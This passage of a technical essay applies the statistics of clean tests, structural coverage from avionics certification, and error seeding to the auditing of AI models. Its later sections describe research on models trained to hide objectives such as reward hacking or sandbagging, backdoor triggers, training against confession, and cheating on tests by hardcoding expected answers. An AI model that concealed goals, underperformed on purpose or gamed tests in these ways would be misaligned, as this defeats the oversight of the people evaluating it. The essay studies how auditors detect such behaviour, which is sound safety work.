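where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species seen exactly once. This is the *Good-Turing estimate*. To see why it works, take one input out of the sample and ask whether its species would be new if it came last. The answer is yes only if no other input belongs to that species. The share of inputs for which this holds is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

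Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crash and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which puts the chance that the next input would take a new path at about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about eight in ten million. The fuzzer had covered an estimated 78 percent of all the paths it could ever reach at 12 hours and 98 percent at 24. After a week, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 reachable paths and no crash.

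Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* defines *residual risk* as the probability that the next test finds a new bug, and *discovery probability* as the probability that it finds anything new. The Good-Turing estimate measures discovery probability. It is an upper limit on residual risk, and often a loose one, because most new paths contain no bug. If the 124.8 million inputs had been independent, the 3/*n* bound would have put the crash rate below about 2.4 in 100 million, over 30 times lower than the Good-Turing estimate. But Böhme's method shows how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach, which a count of clean tests cannot show.

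In trials on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. They can still miss a sudden change. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, the method predicted that 71.7 percent of the program's statements would have been exercised five minutes later. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, because the fuzzer, AFL, had reached a new part of the code. AFL favours inputs that have recently led somewhere new, so its samples are not independent. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later work by Böhme and colleagues found that existing methods significantly underestimate residual risk for such adaptive fuzzers.

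The estimates also cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a crash requires a type of file that the fuzzer never produces, the fuzzer cannot find it, although a user could encounter it on the first day. An auditor applying the method to a language model would also have to decide how to sort the model's answers into kinds, and the number of new "species" would depend on that choice.

### Negative claims about AI models

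Before releasing a model, a developer may want to claim that it lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat this as a statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate, runs *n* independent trials and counts how often the model succeeds. The evaluator may claim that the true rate is below the threshold only if a true rate at the threshold would be unlikely to produce so few successes. When there are no successes, this is the 3/*n* rule. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from evaluations with too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

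Suppose that an evaluator tests 20 capabilities, each at 95 percent confidence, and that the model's true rate is exactly at the threshold for all of them. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one is then 64 percent. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5 percent error by 20, which doubles the number of trials needed for each capability, from about 3 divided by the threshold rate to about 6 divided by it. An evaluator can reduce this number by checking the accumulated evidence after every trial and stopping early under rules fixed beforehand. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this saves up to 40 percent of the trials on average when the capability really is absent.

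AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's figures, if a model answers all of them safely, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. That would still allow up to 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

| Rate of harmful answers | Clean prompts needed to exclude it (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts |
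|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur reviewed eight sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. Seven were big enough to exclude a harm rate of one in 100, but none could exclude one in 1,000. These rates are assumptions, because developers rarely publish measured ones. A clean result on an existing test set is therefore evidence of safety from common kinds of harm, but almost no evidence of safety from rare and catastrophic kinds.

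A model can respond differently to the same task each time, so the size of the sample depends on the number of runs per prompt as well as the number of prompts. Khurdi repeated each task 8 to 32 times, and no model caused damage on every run of any task. Among 13 pairings of model and task that produced damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80 percent of the time. The figure for a second group of models was 57.5 percent, but it came from only five pairings, which Khurdi treats as too few to confirm the first figure. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on just one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need to run the task 18 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once.

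### Whether the tests resemble use

Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives in service its *operational profile*. The 3/*n* bound applies in service only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions. For a reactor protection system, engineers can make a reasonable attempt at matching them by simulating the events that should trigger a shutdown. A language model's profile is harder to match because people use the model for almost anything, and the mix changes from month to month.

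Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The difference is partly intentional, since both sets were designed to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. It is unknown whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

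A clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption about how the tests relate to use, because the failures could all lie in situations that are rare in the tests and common in use. One such assumption is that no situation is more than *w* times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most *w* times the rate in the tests, and the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3*w*/*n*. With 3,000 clean prompts and a *w* of 10, the assessor can exclude failure rates above one in 100, rather than above one in 1,000. If a situation that occurs in use never occurs in the tests, no value of *w* is large enough, and there is no bound.

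A model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested creates such a situation, and so does a backdoor whose trigger phrase the testers do not know.

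## Structural coverage in avionics software certification

Testers may not know which situations they have left out, but with ordinary software they can at least find out which parts of the program their tests never ran. *Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have run, and aviation authorities have required it for decades.

The requirement comes from DO-178, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE write jointly. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, became the usual route to approval by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DO-178C replaced it in 2011 and kept the same graded coverage requirements. Engineers assign software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, set out what each level requires.

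| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |

Tests reach *statement coverage* when they run every statement in the program at least once. *Decision coverage* also requires every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

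### Four tests instead of eight

Suppose a program is allowed to reverse an engine's thrust only if the wheels carry weight (A), the throttle is idle (B) and the pilot has pulled a lever (C). The decision is "A and B and C", and its three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations.

A single test with all three conditions true runs the statement that reverses the thrust, which is enough for statement coverage. The program would pass that test even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Adding a second test, with only the wheel condition (A) false, completes decision coverage, but a program that checked the wheels and ignored the throttle and the lever would pass both tests. MC/DC takes four tests.

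| Test | A | B | C | Thrust reverses? | Condition shown to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | |
| 2 | false | true | true | no | A (compare test 1) |
| 3 | true | false | true | no | B (compare test 1) |
| 4 | true | true | false | no | C (compare test 1) |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A must have caused the change. The same reasoning applies to B and C. If the programmer had forgotten to check the throttle, the software would reverse the thrust in test 3 and expose the mistake.

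A decision with *n* separate conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in level A software from five airborne units. Most had one condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

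Because MC/DC requires fewer tests than exhaustive testing, it can miss some errors. Hayhurst and Veerhusen worked out which ones in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Suppose the requirement is "A and B" and the programmer types "A and C". Three tests give MC/DC for the requirement, and C can be true or false in each, so there are eight possible sets of tests. Six of them produce a wrong result, and one more fails the coverage check when the analyst applies it to the faulty code. In the remaining set, B and C always have the same value, so the tests miss the error.

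Misplaced brackets are harder to catch. The same four tests can satisfy MC/DC for both "A and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or C", and give identical results. A test with A false and C true would distinguish the two expressions, but MC/DC does not require one.

Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. If a warning should come on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would still pass if the programmer had typed almost any other threshold between those values. Hayhurst and colleagues advise testing just below the threshold, exactly on it and just above it.

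### Looking for code that no requirement explains

Developers are supposed to derive tests from the requirements rather than write them to reach coverage. They run the tests and only then measure which code was exercised. According to the official explanation, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, these tests can show that the program does what it should, but they may never run code that no requirement calls for. If the program passes all the tests and the tests exercise all the code, the result is only what the explanation calls "a greater level of confidence" that the program has no unintended functions.

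Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, explain why certifiers also check the tests against the requirements. That check generally reveals functions that the programmers never built, which coverage analysis generally misses, while coverage analysis generally reveals functions that nobody specified. A tester who wrote tests from the code would lose both benefits, because they would be tempted to accept whatever the code does as correct.

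DO-178B lists four explanations for code that the tests did not exercise. The tests may be incomplete, in which case the testers add more. The requirements may be incomplete, in which case someone has to correct them before the testers add tests. The code may be *dead*, meaning that it serves no requirement and can never run in service. Dead code is usually there because a programmer left it behind by mistake, and developers normally remove it. Finally, the code may be *deactivated*, meaning that it is there on purpose but should not run in this configuration, such as a function for equipment that one airline did not buy. The developer keeps deactivated code and shows that it cannot run by accident.

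So a person finds the reason for each gap in coverage, and this can expose an error even when every test has passed. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is that A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B in place of A, but all four tests still give the right answer by coincidence. In two of them B is false, which makes the whole expression false whether or not its second half is true, so those tests don't check the second half. The analyst sees that a test is missing, goes back to the requirement to write it, and should then notice the wrong letter.

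Coverage measured on source code can miss branches in the compiled program, because a compiler can turn one line of source into several machine instructions with branches that the source does not show. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of the source may run 75 percent or less of the statements in the compiled code. For level A software, developers must therefore separately verify any compiled code that they cannot trace back to the source. Coverage tools also produce errors. For *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (2007), Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues built a trial set of programs to check such tools, ran it on three of them and found anomalies in all three.

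### The HETE-2 satellite

Companies rarely publish what their testing finds, so there is little public evidence on whether MC/DC is worth its cost. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, more than 75 percent of respondents said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74 percent said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many also doubted that it found errors ordinary testing would miss.

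Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied the criterion to the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small NASA science satellite built at MIT to study gamma-ray bursts. The software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the satellite pointing in the right direction, and a failure could have ended the mission. They first tested the software against its specification in a simulator, then measured coverage and wrote further tests to fill the gaps.

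The first round of testing found many defects, including a threshold set to 1.7453 radians per second instead of 0.0017453. The coverage analysis then showed that most of the code the tests had missed handled errors. The tests had not simulated a faulty sensor reading, a wrong voltage or a clock that jumped backwards, so the code that handles them had never run. Several of these checks were not in the specification, which is why no test had covered them.

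Most of the missed code worked when the new tests reached it, but some did not. One error-handling routine crashed when a test selected an invalid magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. Another routine discarded the data from all the sun sensors if one of them reported an error, which was sensible during a brief interruption but wrong if that sensor had failed permanently.

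The most instructive error concerned the solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded their state as a single bit, with 1 for deployed. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value became 15 when all four were deployed, but several places in the code still checked for 1. The satellite would have used the wrong inertia matrix, which describes how its mass resists turning, when its paddles were deployed. The matrices for deployed and closed paddles were so similar that nobody had noticed the error in the simulations. The coverage analysis exposed it by showing that the check for 1 was never true.

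Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. MC/DC took little more work than decision coverage would have, because only 11 percent of the decisions had more than one condition.

Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a weaker level of coverage would not have been enough, but their evidence is thin. They found one problem only because MC/DC made them check the second condition of a decision, and they say the problem would have done no damage. Decision coverage would also have caught the paddle error, though they attribute that to luck, because the decision happened to use an "or" and could have used an "and". The case for measuring coverage at all is much stronger, because it led them to errors that careful testing had missed.

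They call the study a single data point. It also lacks a count of the errors that remained after the last test, so nobody can calculate a detection probability from it.

### Coverage as a score

Programmers outside aviation often judge their tests by the percentage of code covered. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined how well coverage predicts whether tests catch errors. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, then measured each set's coverage and its success at catching small errors planted by a tool. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with success. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better as predictors.

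This weakens "100 percent coverage" as a negative finding, because the percentage does not translate into a detection probability. It is less of a problem for DO-178, because Inozemtseva and Holmes drew their test sets at random from existing tests, whereas a certifier wants tests that come from requirements and an explanation for each gap. On HETE-2, the analysts found the paddle error by asking why a line had never run, and a coverage score would not have led them to the error.

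### A trigger without a branch

Structural coverage works best against hidden functions that are triggered only by a rare input. Suppose a programmer adds a rule to a login program that admits anyone who types a certain 20-letter password. Random tests will almost never hit on that password, so a million clean logins would be almost no evidence that the rule is absent. But the rule needs a comparison somewhere in the code, and coverage measurement would show that the comparison never came out true in those logins. An analyst who looks at the uncovered branch can read the rule without having to guess the password.

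A programmer who expects this check can try to avoid an obvious branch by burying the rule in a table of data or in a formula that goes wrong for one input. DO-178 is designed to catch mistakes and leftover code, not to defeat an insider. Even so, it leaves far fewer places to hide a function.

Structural coverage doesn't help in this way with a neural network, because the program that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition and typically executes the same code whatever the input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can therefore reach 100 percent coverage. If the network has a backdoor, its trigger rule is encoded in weights that may also process ordinary inputs. Every test can then use those weights without triggering the backdoor.

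Language models also lack written requirements for their individual parts. In an aircraft program, engineers can trace a piece of code to the requirement it implements, and code without one is suspicious. Nobody wrote a requirement for a particular weight in a language model. An auditor who finds a group of units with no apparent purpose has learned very little, because most other groups have no apparent purpose either. The closest substitute may be the part of a model's activations that the auditor's tools leave unexplained, but that is only an amount and doesn't give the auditor a specific line of code to inspect.

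### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to devise a coverage measure for neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Its tool altered inputs to make several networks trained for the same task disagree and to activate new units. It found thousands of errors, including road scenes in which a self-driving model would have steered into a guard rail. But the tool was also designed to produce disagreements directly, so its success did not show that coverage was a useful guide.

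Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found little support for neuron coverage as a measure of test quality in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Tests they generated to increase coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to produce a narrower range of outputs. Zhou Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended a separate critical study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed that coverage was a less effective guide to defects than the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input affect the output.

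Even full neuron coverage does not rule out a backdoor. It means that each unit has been active at some point, but a trigger could depend on a combination of units that are all active separately in ordinary use. With 1,000 units, each either on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> combinations.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried the equivalent of deleting dead code by removing units that were inactive on clean inputs, in case a backdoor was using them. This worked against simple backdoors. They then showed that an attacker who expects the pruning can make the backdoor share units with the network's normal work, and they added retraining on clean data to counter this. Inactive units are therefore worth examining, but a network with none could still have a backdoor.

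### What aviation authorities propose for machine learning

According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, traditional design assurance is not a sufficient basis for the safety of machine learning systems. NASA slides from 2021 list the challenges that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted its first guidance to address, including the lack of any guarantee that a learned component has no "unintended function". For ordinary code, structural coverage supports the claim that there is no such function.

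EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, a set of checks on both the model and how the developer made it. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says developers would have to show that they selected and labelled suitable data, that the model performs well within a declared range of conditions and copes with disturbances, and that somebody will monitor its performance in service. EASA published a formal proposal for such rules in November 2025 and a third draft of its technical guidance in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal leaves generative AI, which includes chatbots, for later.

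None of this replaces the search for unexplained code. Representative data and good performance are evidence about the conditions that someone declared, and a hidden trigger lies outside them. The authorities seem to accept this gap and restrict machine learning accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, report that EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B. The draft of ED-324, a joint American and European standard for machine learning, covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for more critical levels. The target date for publication is 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

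The FAA has preferred to start from particular products. Its test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The software is level D, where even ordinary code needs no structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report an FAA complaint that the draft joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. Model auditors have reason to share this concern, since a developer can follow a sound process and still produce a model with a goal that nobody intended.

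In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) explore what a level A argument could look like for hypothetical neural networks that use cameras to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. The report was written for the FAA but does not represent its policy. It organises the argument around three properties. *Intent* means that the developers have correctly defined what the system should do. *Correctness* means that the system does this under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond what the intended behaviour requires has no unacceptable effect.

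Innocuity is the property closest to "no unintended functions". Paul and colleagues try to establish it by listing the ways a wrong output could endanger the aircraft and writing requirements for the rest of the system to catch it. For example, three cameras feed three separate subsystems, and if the subsystems' results all disagree for 10 cycles in a row, the flight computer must announce a failure. Paul and colleagues do not look for extra functions inside the network; they found it difficult to trace requirements to particular parts of a model.

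This can work without anyone knowing why a network went wrong, but only if the networks go wrong in different ways. Networks trained on similar data may share an error, as separately written programs sometimes do. If all three had the same hidden flaw, their outputs could agree and still steer the aircraft off the runway.

One of the precautions Paul and colleagues propose would suit model audits unchanged. They want the data for development and the data for final evaluation kept separate, with neither activity having access to the other's data. Otherwise, developers might unintentionally produce a model that does well only on the final evaluation. An AI developer who trains a model on an auditor's test prompts creates the same problem, and the next clean result on those prompts is much weaker evidence.

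## Planted flaws as a measure of what auditors miss

Dupuy and Leveson could not calculate a detection probability for their satellite tests because nobody knew how many errors remained after the last test. In *error seeding*, someone plants a known number of flaws in a program without telling the testers. Cameron (2013) explains in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that if the planted flaws are representative of real ones, the share that testers find measures how effective the testing has been.

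Suppose that someone plants 20 flaws in a program. The testers find 15 of them, along with 30 natural flaws that the programmers made by accident. They have found 75 percent of the planted flaws. If natural flaws are equally easy to find, the 30 are also about 75 percent of the total, so the program had about 40 natural flaws and 10 remain. In general,

natural flaws ≈ natural flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws found.

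*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a study for the US Air Force, credits the suggestion to Harlan Mills. The method comes from wildlife surveys, in which biologists tag some animals, release them and see what share of the next catch has tags. In a variant that needs no planted errors, two testers search the same program separately, and the errors one tester finds serve as the tags. In the study's example, a program has 100 errors, one tester finds 20, the other finds 25, and 6 errors are on both lists. The estimate is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. If 5 errors had been on both lists, the estimate would have been exactly 100, and with 4 it would have been 125.

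Small numbers cause the same problem when testers plant flaws. If a search finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its detection probability could plausibly be from 51 to 91 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Between 3 and 29 natural flaws could then remain, rather than the estimated 10. To show with 95 percent confidence that a search misses fewer than 5 percent of flaws like the planted ones, an assessor would have to plant 59 flaws, and the search would have to find them all.

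### When natural flaws are harder to find

Planting more flaws makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error if natural flaws are harder to find. Suppose that in the example the testers find natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, or 37.5 percent of the time. The program then had 80 natural flaws and 50 remain, five times the estimate. The testers couldn't tell, because they would have found 15 planted flaws and 30 natural ones in either case.

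The Air Force study predicted this kind of mistake. The general impression at the time was that any tester would quickly find some errors, while testers consistently missed others. If so, the estimate would cover only the easier errors. One remedy in the study is to group errors by how hard they are to find and estimate each group separately, but this helps only if the planted errors include some from the hardest group.

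*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment on 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task. Researchers planted errors one at a time, producing 408 faulty versions, and measured how long each ran on average before it failed. Some errors of both kinds, planted and natural, were very hard to find, so the researchers accepted that the two kinds were about equally difficult. However, difficulty varied within each kind, and planted errors occasionally corrected natural ones.

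A tester who wants a rough count of the remaining bugs may be able to tolerate this variation, because easy and hard bugs partly average out. An average is less useful to an auditor checking a model for one particular hidden goal, since that goal may be hard to find.

### Planting faults automatically

*Mutation testing* uses a tool to plant flaws in a program. The tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus or a missing statement. The program's tests catch a mutant if they give a different result on it than on the original, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants they catch. Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to judge tests in their study of code coverage.

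Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined how well mutants stand in for programmers' mistakes. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they compared sets of tests that missed it with otherwise identical sets that caught it because one test had been added or improved. They generated 230,000 mutants to see whether tests that catch mutants also catch real faults.

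Mutants were connected with 73 percent of the real faults. Another 10 percent would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17 percent had no connection with mutants, so a tester could have caught every mutant and still missed those faults. Even so, mutation scores predicted the detection of real faults better than statement coverage did. In 258 of the 480 comparisons, the test that exposed the fault did not increase coverage, so a coverage report would not have shown that anything was missing.

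Just and colleagues also measured detection on the real faults directly. Three automatic test-writing tools produced 35,141 sets of tests for the repaired programs. About 20 percent of the sets caught the real fault when run on the faulty version, and together the sets caught 198 of the 357 faults. These figures do not depend on how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. But somebody had already found and repaired all 357 faults, so the collection contains none that everybody missed.

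Andrews (2005) also concluded that mutants are similar to real faults. Hand-planted faults, however, seemed harder to detect than real ones, so there is some reason not to assume that planted flaws are always easier to find. If this holds generally, estimates of detection probability based on hand-planted faults will be too low, which is safer than being too high.

### Testing the laboratories that look for chemical weapons

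Resemblance is less of a problem for chemists, because they can plant the same substance that a search is meant to find. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, sends samples from inspections and suspected attacks to outside laboratories. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must meet a quality standard and pass proficiency tests to become eligible for this work, and must keep passing the tests to stay eligible.

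For each test, one laboratory prepares the samples by adding several chemicals linked to weapons to a solid or a liquid, at 1 to 50 parts per million (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026, *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*). It often adds diesel fuel or other substances to make the chemicals harder to identify. The other laboratories cannot just check for a short list of chemicals, because the treaty covers whole classes of them, and the class that includes the nerve agent sarin has hundreds of members. To succeed, they must confirm each chemical with at least two analytical techniques.

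| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every planted chemical, with sufficient data |
| B | Identified all but one |
| C | Identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there |

Under OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory is eligible for designation if it scored three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. After an unsuccessful test, OPCW can suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation, and either way it stops sending the laboratory real samples. A laboratory that makes an error must also report the cause and the remedy before it may take another test. In March 2026, 29 laboratories were designated, 4 of which were suspended.

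In the round that ended in March 2026, 25 laboratories looked for seven chemicals, and OPCW (2026) awarded 12 A's, 8 B's, 3 C's and 2 D's. Out of 175 possible identifications, the laboratories named the right chemical 170 times (97 percent) but supplied sufficient data only 147 times (84 percent). A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for every one.

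A high average detection rate can hide a flaw that most searchers miss. A year earlier, 23 laboratories had submitted reports on eight planted chemicals, and the results in OPCW (2025) show that they reported the right chemical 83 percent of the time. Yet 16 of the 23 missed the same one, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide. Two laboratories picked at random would both have missed it 47 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if laboratories missed chemicals independently at the average rate. A second search therefore adds much less when both searchers tend to miss the same things.

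The F for false alarms also affects how laboratories work. Koester and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore in California describe a close call in an earlier test. Their instrument recorded a substance's *mass spectrum*, a pattern of molecular fragments that chemists use to identify it, and a standard database matched it to one compound with a high score. The chemists made that compound, and its spectrum differed from the sample's. The database entry was wrong, and the sample contained another compound with the same chemical formula, a breakdown product of mustard gas. Auditors who read a model's activations depend on labels much as chemists depend on database entries.

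The OPCW's tests show whether a particular laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, can find chemicals that someone else has planted. Unlike error seeding, they do not estimate how many chemicals remain undetected in some other sample. The laboratories know they are taking a test, though, and may take more care than usual.

### Planted behaviours in AI models

AI researchers have begun to test model auditors in a similar way. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue *reward hacking* and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Four human teams audited the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

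Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a detection probability from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on another. Once the auditors learn what the planted flaw was, they can't repeat the test.

For the AuditBench study, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because researchers can restart it from scratch as often as they like. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into four copies of a model in different ways, producing 56 models.

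The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word pieces), it gave 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

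| Tool in addition to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the opening words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
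| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, tried them all and returned the results. Without it, the agent used the same methods poorly. The agent never used the tool for continuing raw text in two thirds of the audits where it had that tool.

The best-performing tools were all black-box. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internals, helped mainly with the easiest quarter of the models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the half with the strongest training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some models were exceptions. On one biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. But that model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues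 had used while developing their tools, so these results may be too favourable.

The training method mattered more than most of the tools. Half the models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model showed that behaviour. The other half had learned from sample conversations. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of audits on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent and the four groups are equal in size, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the conversation-trained models.

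Training models not to confess made auditing harder. The milder method trained them only on answers that gave nothing away, while the stronger one also trained them against examples of confessions. For conversation-trained models that received the stronger method, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### What a success rate leaves out

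Repeating an audit that has a 50 percent success rate halves the chance of a miss only if every flaw is equally hard to find, and in AuditBench the differences are large. Using chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, or 15 in 16, but found the bias against regulation in only 1 in 16 audits of the model described above. The average success rate for these two flaws is 50 percent. After two independent audits for each flaw, the average chance of a miss is 44 percent, rather than the 25 percent that equal difficulty would give, because the second audit mostly finds what the first already found.

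A different tool can help more. Petri's summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate, but they helped it find a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. They also distracted it from the concern for animal welfare, which it found only 37 times. An auditor could get the benefits of both methods by running one audit with the summaries and one with chat alone, though every extra report also brings more false leads.

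Auditors missed some flaws even after a tool had found evidence of them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not look for this kind of cheating. A detection probability therefore depends on both the tool and the auditor, and a more capable auditor might do better with the same tool. The OPCW accounts for this by grading the laboratory and not just its instruments.

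AuditBench cannot measure a false alarm rate. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent must always make 10 guesses, so it never has to decide whether a model is sound. That is the main decision in a real audit, where nobody scores the guesses afterwards.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include models without a planted flaw. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which could make a dangerous model look harmless in a test of its abilities. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password raised their scores by at least 10 percentage points, which confirmed that the planted flaw was there. The other three performed at full ability, but the team could give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

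After 160 hours, the auditing team had judged only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three sound models and one of the two flawed ones, so the only model it cleared was flawed. After 80 more hours with wider access, it had two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. The result still shows how false alarms can make a negative finding worthless, even when auditors catch some flaws.

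### Whether goals from ordinary training resemble planted ones

AuditBench measures how often a given auditor, with a given tool and amount of effort, detects its planted behaviours. If there were no false alarms, an audit with a 58 percent detection rate that found nothing would lower a 10 percent suspicion to about 4.5 percent, while one with a 22 percent rate would lower it only to about 8 percent. An auditor who applies either rate to a goal that arose in ordinary training has to assume that the goal is about as easy to find as the planted behaviours.

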